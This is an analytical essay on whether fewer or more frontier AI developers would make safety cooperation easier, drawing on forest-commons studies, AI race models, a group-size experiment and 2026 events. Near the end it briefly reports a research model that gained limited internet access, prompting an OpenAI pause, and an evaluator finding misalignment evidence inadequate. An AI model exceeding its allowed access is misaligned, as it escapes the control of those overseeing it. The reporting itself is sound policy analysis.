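The best group sizes in Wolong and Kumaon differ widely even when counted in people. The best groups in Wolong had about 30 people, by Casari and Tagliapietra's conversion. Those in Kumaon would have had between 275 and 360 if their households were the same size as Trentino's.

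Part of the disagreement comes from the samples. A study can credibly report a peak only within the range of group sizes it covers, and "medium" has meant the middle of whatever range the researchers observed. The Wolong study could not have found a peak at 70 households because its largest group had 16, and the Kumaon study could not have found one at nine because its smallest council had 10.

A single theory could still explain these cases if the best size depends on local costs. In the earlier example of a forest with a guard, the best size was √(K/a), where K is the guard's wage and a is the cost of reaching agreement for each household in the group. K/a would have to be about 60 times higher to move the best size from 9 households to 70, which is possible given how differently the two places pay for monitoring. But the theory predicts a peak only if K and a are measured beforehand, since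 values chosen afterwards could fit any peak.

The lower limit in Kumaon is better supported than the upper one, because we can estimate it from costs without looking at how small councils performed. If each household gave about 32 rupees, as in the medium-sized villages, it would take about 25 households to pay a guard for the winter, and the councils with 30 or fewer households did raise far too little. We can't estimate the upper limit this way, because Agrawal and Goyal did not measure how the cost of coordination or the chance of excluding a household changed with group size.

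## What would the finding predict for the number of frontier AI developers?

The forest studies do not give a best number of frontier AI developers. The lower end of the Kumaon curve has better evidence behind it but hardly applies to AI, because a single large developer could pay for its own monitoring. The upper end applies more easily, since many developers may be harder to watch and exclude than a few. Taken at face value, the model would therefore mostly predict that fewer developers is better. But it leaves out the main argument for having more, that a very small number would hold a great deal of power.

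### Who has applied these ideas to AI?

Most writers who apply Ostrom's work to AI use her principles for designing institutions, not the research on group size. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) sorts the resources that people might share into data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. For each, it examines whether institutions have the eight features that Ostrom found in long-lasting commons, such as clear boundaries and penalties that fit the offence. Clear boundaries require a group to define its members, but the paper does not propose how many there should be. OwnYourAI's *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* summarises a 2025 journal article that applies the same principles to the United States, China and the European Union. In this case the users are governments, and the recommendation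 is for several overlapping institutions instead of one central body.

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) comes closest to a group-size argument. In its model, researchers decide whether to follow an ethical norm, which means giving up some of their own payoff. If too few members of a group comply, everyone in it risks a loss. Suppose that half the group must comply, that each member loses 50 points on average if too few do, and that each of the other members is as likely to comply as not. One member's choice then decides the outcome 50 per cent of the time in a group of two, 25 per cent in a group of ten and 18 per cent in a group of twenty. Complying therefore saves that member an average of about 25, 12 and 9 points respectively. If complying means giving up 10 points, the member gains by doing so in the two smaller groups but not in the largest.

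LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation gets steadily harder as groups grow, so mid-sized groups have no advantage over small ones. Their model doesn't include a guard whose wage the members must share, so small groups are not at a disadvantage. However, the groups are laboratories or university departments, and their members are individual researchers. LaCroix and Mohseni recommend many small groups that can copy one another's successes, which is not an argument for having few companies.

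Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, do treat companies as the members. The three, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that each company may cut back on safety to keep up with the others, even if all would prefer that nobody did. They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: trust, large shared gains from cooperating, large shared losses from not cooperating, little to lose if others cheat, and little to gain from cheating. The number of companies is not on the list, but it could affect several of these conditions. For example, three companies may find it easier to trust one another than twenty would.

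In a review summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum found that writing on AI generally has weak links to the social science of collective action. None of these works derives a best number of developers. The predictions below extend Agrawal and Goyal's village model to companies, which Agrawal and Goyal did not do themselves.

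### What would the developers be sharing?

The group-size model applies to AI developers only if they share a resource that one of them can deplete at the others' expense, as one user can deplete a forest. An AI model is a poor fit because one customer's use barely reduces what is left for others. Published safety research does not fit either, since any number of developers can use it without depleting it.

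One candidate for the shared resource is a margin of safety against a serious accident. Hospitals, regulators and software maintainers can handle only so many problems at once. Suppose that maintainers can fix 100 serious software flaws a month, and that each developer's model helps attackers find 15. The maintainers could keep up with the 90 flaws found using six developers' models, but a seventh developer would raise the total to 105 and leave every developer's customers exposed.

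Public trust is another possible shared resource. If one developer causes a disaster, governments may restrict all of them. Developers share trust less completely than users share a forest, though, because a careful developer might win customers from a rival that has just had an accident.

Good management would mean few serious accidents, but these may be too rare to serve as a measure. Trust is a poor substitute because it can stay high when developers hide their failures. Askell and colleagues suggest a more useful standard, under which development is responsible if the risks are at levels most people would tolerate and there is enough evidence to support the risk estimates. By that standard, a developer that has avoided accidents only by luck is not managing the resource well.

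### Do the model's conditions hold?

Useful monitoring probably has a high fixed cost. An evaluator needs specialist staff, computing power and secure access to unreleased models before it can test anything. Verifying how developers use computing power also requires a large minimum outlay, because if inspectors cover only half of the world's large data centres, a developer can train its riskiest models in the other half. But part of the cost rises with the number of developers, because each new model needs its own tests.

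Exclusion is imperfect because a developer that breaks the rules can carry on unless somebody cuts off its chips, customers or licence. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often cannot monitor how people use them. Newcomers may also catch up quickly. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that a frontier model earns back much of its cost in the few months before competitors match it.

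The model gives an upper limit only if exclusion gets weaker as the number of developers grows, and it is less clear that this would happen. A village council has to recognise and confront each offender. But if one government controlled the supply of advanced chips, it might be able to cut off the twentieth developer as easily as the third.

The model also assumes that members pay for monitoring themselves. If governments paid, as the Wolong reserve's administration did for forest patrols, the fixed cost would no longer put a small group at a disadvantage. If developers paid, a few rich companies might easily fund an evaluator, but they could also compromise its independence. With three developers, each would provide a third of the evaluator's income and could threaten to withdraw it, whereas with twenty each would provide only 5 per cent. A compulsory levy would help by making it harder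 for developers to withdraw their funding.

Developers that can afford monitoring also don't necessarily pay for it. The columnist Parmy Olson suggests in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that everyone working mainly on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Unlike the model's identical households, developers differ from one another. Some lead and others trail, some sell access to their models while others give them away, and they answer to different governments. A trailing developer may gain more than the leader from skipping a safety test, so an agreement could fail even among only three developers.

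Finally, the number of developers depends on the cost of training, on investors and on the rules themselves, whereas the size of a Kumaon village was largely fixed by history. Suppose a government introduces strict safety tests that prevent accidents but also drive small developers out of business. A researcher would later find fewer developers and fewer accidents, even if the number of developers had no effect on accidents.

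### What the village model implies for companies

Suppose, using invented figures, that independent monitoring costs 300 million dollars a year, plus 20 million for each developer, and that n developers split the bill equally. A developer that breaks the rules risks losing access to chips and customers. As in the village, it stays in the arrangement only if its expected loss from exclusion is at least as large as what it has to pay. Obeying the rules may also cost it money, for example by delaying a release.

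| Value of access to each developer ($ million a year) | Cost of delays ($ million a year) | Chance of exclusion | Numbers of developers at which it pays to stay in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0 | exp(−n/10) | 1 to 43 |
| 2,000 | 500 | exp(−n/10) | 1 to 13 |
| 2,000 | 500 | 50% at any number | Any number |
| 200 | 0 | exp(−n/10) | 3 to 16 |
| 200 | 0 | 50% at any number | 4 or more |

If access is worth 2 billion dollars a year to each developer, monitoring requires no minimum number of developers, because its fixed cost is only 15 per cent of that value. In the earlier village example, a guard cost 16 times what the forest was worth to one household. If access were worth a tenth as much, small groups would again be at a disadvantage, because one or two developers could not justify the expense.

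The upper limit depends on different figures. Delays costing 500 million dollars a year lower it from 43 developers to 13, so the cost of obeying the rules can matter far more than the evaluator's fee. There is no upper limit if the chance of exclusion stays at 50 per cent regardless of the number of developers.

The model therefore supports "fewer is easier" only if developers are rich compared with the cost of monitoring and each additional developer makes violations harder to detect or punish. The first condition seems likely to hold for the largest companies. The second depends on who controls chips and on whether rule-breakers can switch to models that are free to download.

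### Where the comparison breaks down

Villagers who ruin their forest lose their own firewood, but much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people who had no part in building the system. Suppose an accident would cost society $100 billion, but the developer could pay only $10 billion before going bankrupt. Suppose also that a precaution costing $50 million a year would lower the annual chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution would be worth $100 million a year to society but only $10 million to the developer, so the developer would save money by leaving it out.

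A household with a forest to itself would have good reason to protect it, but the world's only frontier AI developer could still take too much risk with other people's lives. Reducing the number of developers therefore cannot solve this problem. Askell and colleagues argue that other industries avoid cutting corners mainly because regulation, liability and customers make companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* is pessimistic about this remedy because those with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so.

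Developers also lack the legal standing of a forest council. Ostrom's principles include a right to organise, which Kumaon's councils received in 1931. Competitors that make agreements may break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop companies from fixing prices. Lawfare lists joint testing, reports of near misses and agreed pauses among the ways developers could cooperate, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that even sharing safety information could be illegal unless an intermediary handles it. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that four consumers have already sued over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

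The finding is also hard to apply because nearly every group in the field studies had more members than the handful of companies developing frontier AI. Wolong did have many groups that small, but a company with thousands of employees and its own lawyers is so different from a household that a peak at nine households can't be used to predict how well nine developers would do.

Even the number of actors to compare with forest and irrigation groups is disputed. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) counts universities, governments and open-source communities along with companies, and concludes that the number of actors is large and growing. The group may have only a few members if the shared resource is public trust in the leading companies, but it could have many thousands if the resource is a safety margin that anyone with a downloaded model can use up.

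### The case for fewer developers

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, compares the effects of having one project or several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Forethought expects that merging the Western projects would reduce the pressure to release a system before a rival does, giving developers more time for safety work and making it easier to pause before building systems far more capable than people.

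Fewer projects may also be easier to protect from thieves. If five companies each hold a dangerous model, a thief needs to get past only the weakest of their five security systems. A single large project would need only one system and would have more money to spend on it. Governments might also find fewer projects easier to oversee. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that, because only a few firms build frontier systems, the law can deal with them without a massive increase in the government's capacity.

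A further argument is that one careless AI developer might cause a catastrophe even if most developers behave well. In a village of 70 households, by contrast, the forest survives if one thief takes a few loads of wood. If each developer independently has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 2 per cent with one developer and 18 per cent with ten.

These advantages are less certain than they look. Forethought points out that teams within one project could still race, and that regulation could slow a race between several projects. Merging the Western projects might lead China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal the results. A very large project would also have many buildings and employees to secure.

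Having few developers does not guarantee agreement either. Hoffman (2026), in *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely*, doubts that developers could restrain themselves the way an oil cartel does, partly because Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want to join. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames the current race on "a handful of unencumbered tech companies". If a handful of companies are already racing, having slightly fewer may change little.

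### The case for more developers

Forest studies measure budgets, patrols and trees, but not how much power a forest council has over the rest of society. For AI, that power could matter more than anything else. Forethought expects a single project to have more resources than any one of several competitors and closer ties to the government. There would also be fewer outsiders with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. In the worst case, a small group could use the most advanced systems to seize permanent control of a country.

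Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that many leaders of today's laboratories are thoughtful people, but argues that good intentions are not a system of governance. *AI centralization and the one ring* argues more generally that society works fairly well because many people of roughly similar power influence and depend on one another. It warns that someone who no longer needs anybody else is free of that pressure and may behave much worse, however decent they were before.

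Competition also gives more people access to advanced AI, because companies have to sell better products at lower prices to keep their customers. It can even improve safety. Forethought notes that rivals have reason to examine one another's systems, and to publish safety research to look more responsible. They may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer. The Civitas Institute thinks this works only if customers know the risks, and that their knowledge is arguably improving. Askell and colleagues were more doubtful, because most buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI system any better than passengers can judge an aircraft's software.

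Supporters of a single project could reply that good design would limit its power, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But Forethought considers such safeguards weaker than real competition, because a government could reverse them by changing its policy.

The argument about power is much stronger against having one developer than in favour of having dozens. If developers are equally powerful, adding a second reduces the largest share of power from 100 per cent to 50, while adding an eleventh reduces it only from 10 per cent to about 9. The argument about racing is also strongest when comparing one developer with two, because a lone developer has nobody to race. The two arguments therefore conflict most over that step, and the forest studies offer no guidance on it.

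Forethought considers the overall effect of merging the Western projects very unclear, but its best guess is that merging would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This judgment is about whether to have one project or several, so it is not a reason to prefer, say, five developers to fifteen.

### Does any number follow?

Even if power is left aside, the number of developers could affect safety in several ways. Suppose again that each developer has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but that every rival has some chance of noticing the mistake in time and getting it fixed. If all these chances are independent, the overall chance of a disaster is:

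| Developers | Rivals never notice | Each rival has a 5% chance of noticing | Each rival has a 20% chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 6.7% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 11.9% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 14.1% | 0.6% |

If rivals never notice, every extra developer adds to the danger. If each rival has a 20 per cent chance of noticing, four developers are more dangerous than one or twenty, which is the reverse of the forest curve. The last column is probably too optimistic, because companies keep their systems secret and tend to share the same blind spots. We can't tell from studies of forests which column is right.

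The finding does not imply a particular number of frontier AI developers, or even that a mid-sized group is generally best. Applying the model to a given set of developers would require measuring the cost of independent monitoring, the cost of obeying the rules, and the chance of excluding a developer that breaks them. If that chance fell sharply with each new entrant, there would be a case for limiting entry on safety grounds, but it would have to be weighed against the power that limits would give existing developers.

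## What do race models, small-group experiments and recent events say about that number?

Economists and philosophers have also modelled AI developers directly, as rivals in a race. In most of these models, a disaster becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows, and in none of them is the best number of competing companies greater than one. Smaller groups also did better in an experiment on binding agreements, where groups of four reached agreement far more often than groups of eight or twelve. But in one recent model, a shared rule on speed reduces the danger much more than removing a rival does.

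### Teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own working AI at 1, a rival's at 1 − e, where e is the teams' "enmity", and a disaster at 0. If μ is small, cutting corners decides the race, but if μ is 5, the strongest team can lead the weakest in capability by up to five times what a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

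Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, so the expected gain is ε·s·e/μ. The cost is a higher risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The two balance when

s = μ / (e·n)

If μ is at least e·n (enmity times the number of teams), teams take every precaution. Otherwise, adding teams lowers safety, because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the disaster it might cause. Enmity and the number of teams matter only through their product, so halving enmity would make up for doubling the number of teams.

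The effect of extra teams also depends on what they know. With an enmity of 0.5, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

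Extra teams matter least when capability counts for much more than cutting corners. When μ is 5 and teams have no information about capability, the chance of disaster stays at zero for up to ten teams and reaches 9 per cent with eleven. If teams know everyone's capability, the strongest team takes just enough risk to stop the second from overtaking it. More teams then make the race more dangerous because the top two are usually closer in capability.

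When each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the danger. Only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With μ at 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3.0 per cent with two teams to 1.25 per cent with four, then rises to 10 per cent with nine and 55 per cent with twenty. Four is therefore the safest number, though for reasons unrelated to the cost of guards. The safest number is eight if μ is 10 and two if μ is 2.

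A single team would still be safer than four in this model, because it would have no rivals and so no reason to skip precautions. That assumes the only drawback of precautions is that they slow a team down, which is doubtful for a real company. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and think dividing them would help only in very specific situations.

### Newer models of competing companies

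In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide their resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Below a "critical market size", companies expect to gain from building artificial general intelligence, while above it they race even though they expect success to leave them worse off, because a rival's disaster would hurt them anyway. This threshold is not the best number of companies.

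Who joins the race can matter as much as how many join. A government project that put safety first could improve outcomes and make private competitors more cautious, according to an account of the work by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026). The school also suggests that when there are few companies, giving them more resources may improve safety, because they can then invest in both safety and speed.

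*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives figures for different numbers of labs. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Going faster leaves less time to learn how to make those models safe. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the future value of every lab, but each lab considers only its own share of that loss. An early lead also improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

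A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard, a measure of accumulated risk, by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first part grows with N because each lab bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates. The second part grows because each lab has more rivals to take the prize from. With one lab, the expression equals r, as it does under a rule that sets the best common pace for all labs.

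| | Reduction in hazard needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all labs | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |

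Going from three labs to two cuts the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points. Keeping all three but removing the reward for arriving first cuts it by 63 points, and a common rule cuts it by 69 points. A fifth lab makes no difference, because four labs already spend everything they can on capability. If only one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow down a little and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. That drop is about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three to the rule.

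The exact percentages deserve little weight. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their computing power on capability. If the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs were 25 per cent instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4 per cent, which is still a large reduction but from a much lower starting risk.

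In another version, each lab adds a fixed hazard. The pressure to race then peaks at three labs and eases slightly with four or five, because with more rivals each lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize and a head start raises that chance by less. The chance of catastrophe still rises with every lab from one to five, because each adds its own hazard. None of these models accounts for the power that a single lab would hold.

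Whether companies race may depend on how dangerous racing is, not only on how many companies there are. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that can change speed at any time while safety knowledge advances steadily. Suppose each company's profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced and by 4 per cent if both kept pace with safety. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster of more than about 6 per cent a year, both do better by keeping pace, but each might still gain by breaking away. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies always race when the danger is low enough, may either race or hold back when it is moderate, and do not both race without limit when it is high.

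Restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while, because a company that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, but the teams in their analysis choose a safety level only once. AI companies release models repeatedly and can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness seems more relevant.

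### Experiments with races and agreements

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a game in which they repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Participants responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. This supports the idea that trailing developers are harder to restrain.

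In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI agents play a similar game in groups of two to five. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one, but a winner who had made many unsafe moves was more likely to lose everything. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between AI models. This is weak evidence about companies, because some of the agents could recite the rules but could not keep track of the game.

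A German experiment addresses more directly whether developers could agree on binding rules. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, assigned 308 students to groups of four, eight or twelve, which stayed together for 20 rounds. The students came from Frankfurt's participant pool and took part online in 2020.

Each student received 10 points a round and could put any of them into a common project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 2.4 and divided the result equally among the group. Before contributing, students said whether they were willing to commit all their points. Those who were willing then voted on whether to make the commitment binding, and a single "no" blocked it. If the vote passed, each member of the agreement paid one point towards its cost. Everyone else could still contribute as little as they liked.

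In a group of four, each student earned 23 points if everyone committed and 10 if nobody contributed. If three committed and the fourth contributed nothing, the three earned 17 each and the fourth earned 28. The three were still much better off than with no agreement, but some students refused to let anyone profit from staying out.

| | Groups of four | Groups of eight | Groups of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
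| Number of groups | 14 | 15 | 11 |
| Rounds with a binding agreement | 38.9% | 14.7% | 11.4% |
| Proposed agreements that included everyone | 36.9% | 11.8% | 2.3% |
| Success rate of proposals that included at least three-quarters of the group, but not everyone | 44.4% | 10.5% | 12.8% |
| Groups with a member who always rejected such proposals | 42% | 77% | 90% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 points | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

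Around 20 per cent of students always voted against agreements that included most of the group but not everyone. Their share was about the same in groups of every size, but a larger group was more likely to contain at least one such student. Nearly all of them voted in favour when everybody joined. But after an agreement failed, students who had stayed out were less likely to join in the next round in larger groups (28 per cent) than in groups of four (45 per cent).

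An agreement covering a given share of the group was equally profitable in groups of every size. This isolates the effect of group size, but it also removes any advantage a large group might have in sharing a fixed cost. The students were anonymous and could not talk, whereas companies can negotiate for months and offer one another something in return. The experiment also cannot show that four is the best group size, because it had no groups of two or three.

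The need for unanimity probably explains much of the difference between this experiment and the forest councils. Detemple and Kosfeld ask how the medium-sized groups in Agrawal and Goyal's study, with 60 to 80 households, avoided the problem. These groups may have avoided it because Kumaon's councils had legal authority and did not need every household's consent.

### How many frontier developers are there?

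The answer in December 2026 depends on how close to the best models a developer has to be.

| Definition | Developers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of the strongest public models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
| Also the other American companies in the White House accord that train such models | Meta, xAI | 5 |
| Also leading Chinese makers of open-weight models | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | 9 |
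| Also other large companies with advanced models of their own | Huawei, Microsoft, Xiaohongshu | 12 |

The gap between the first two rows is large. On an index of model capability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026 and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. The best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leaders. The last two rows are approximate, since other companies could arguably be included in them.

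If the experiment is any guide, a voluntary agreement among the first three or five companies would be difficult, and one among nine or twelve would be much harder. An agreement that left out the Chinese companies would resemble the incomplete agreements that some students always rejected. A company might refuse to join an agreement that didn't bind a competitor, even if the company would gain from joining.

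### What the developers do together

So far, developers have cooperated mostly by sharing information and testing models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested some of each other's models for unsafe behaviour. Such cooperation can succeed even if some developers don't take part, because a warning about a security flaw is useful to whoever receives it.

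The American government also tests models for several companies, so each doesn't have to find its own evaluator. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* describes an agreement for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to assess those three companies' models before release. In August 2026, the White House met a larger group of companies to discuss a framework for vetting new models. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework was voluntary and that only companies that might take part would see its details. According to the headline of *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), smaller labs were unhappy about this.

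On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, note that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

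The accord shows that six companies can agree, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so it doesn't show that they can bind themselves. Gan's model suggests that if audits led three racing labs to raise the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 54 per cent.

### Pauses, reviews and a proposed compact

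Developers can pause without an agreement. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had also announced a two-week pause of some training in August. The number of rivals does not explain the September pause, because OpenAI was responding to its own incident and needed nobody's consent. It could also check its own compliance more easily than a competitor's. Competition might explain why the pause lasted only 11 days, but so might the time it took to fix the problem.

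Anthropic's delay is a clearer case of voluntary restraint. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down, and Fudenberg and Koh report that the leaders of other American AI companies soon voiced support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. This estimate fits Gan's finding that one lab's restraint achieves little.

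Differences in strength between companies may have made Anthropic's delay easier. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader can wait while the company behind keeps racing, and Anthropic had one of the strongest AI systems. But this does not explain why Anthropic delayed when other leading companies announced no such delay, and a company's beliefs about risk may matter as much as its position.

Rivalry had a more direct effect on verification. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. A lone developer would have had no competitor to hide the evidence from, but one serious rival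 is enough to create this problem, so having three developers instead of twelve would not remove it.

METR had also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In October it tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The problem was the quality of the evidence about one company's models, and the number of other companies would not change that.

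Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would involve governments instead. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The G20 has 21 members and normally works by consensus, so a single government could block the compact, much as one student could block an agreement in the experiment. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI. A government can bind every developer in its territory by law, whether there are three or twelve, but no government has authority over both the American and the Chinese companies.
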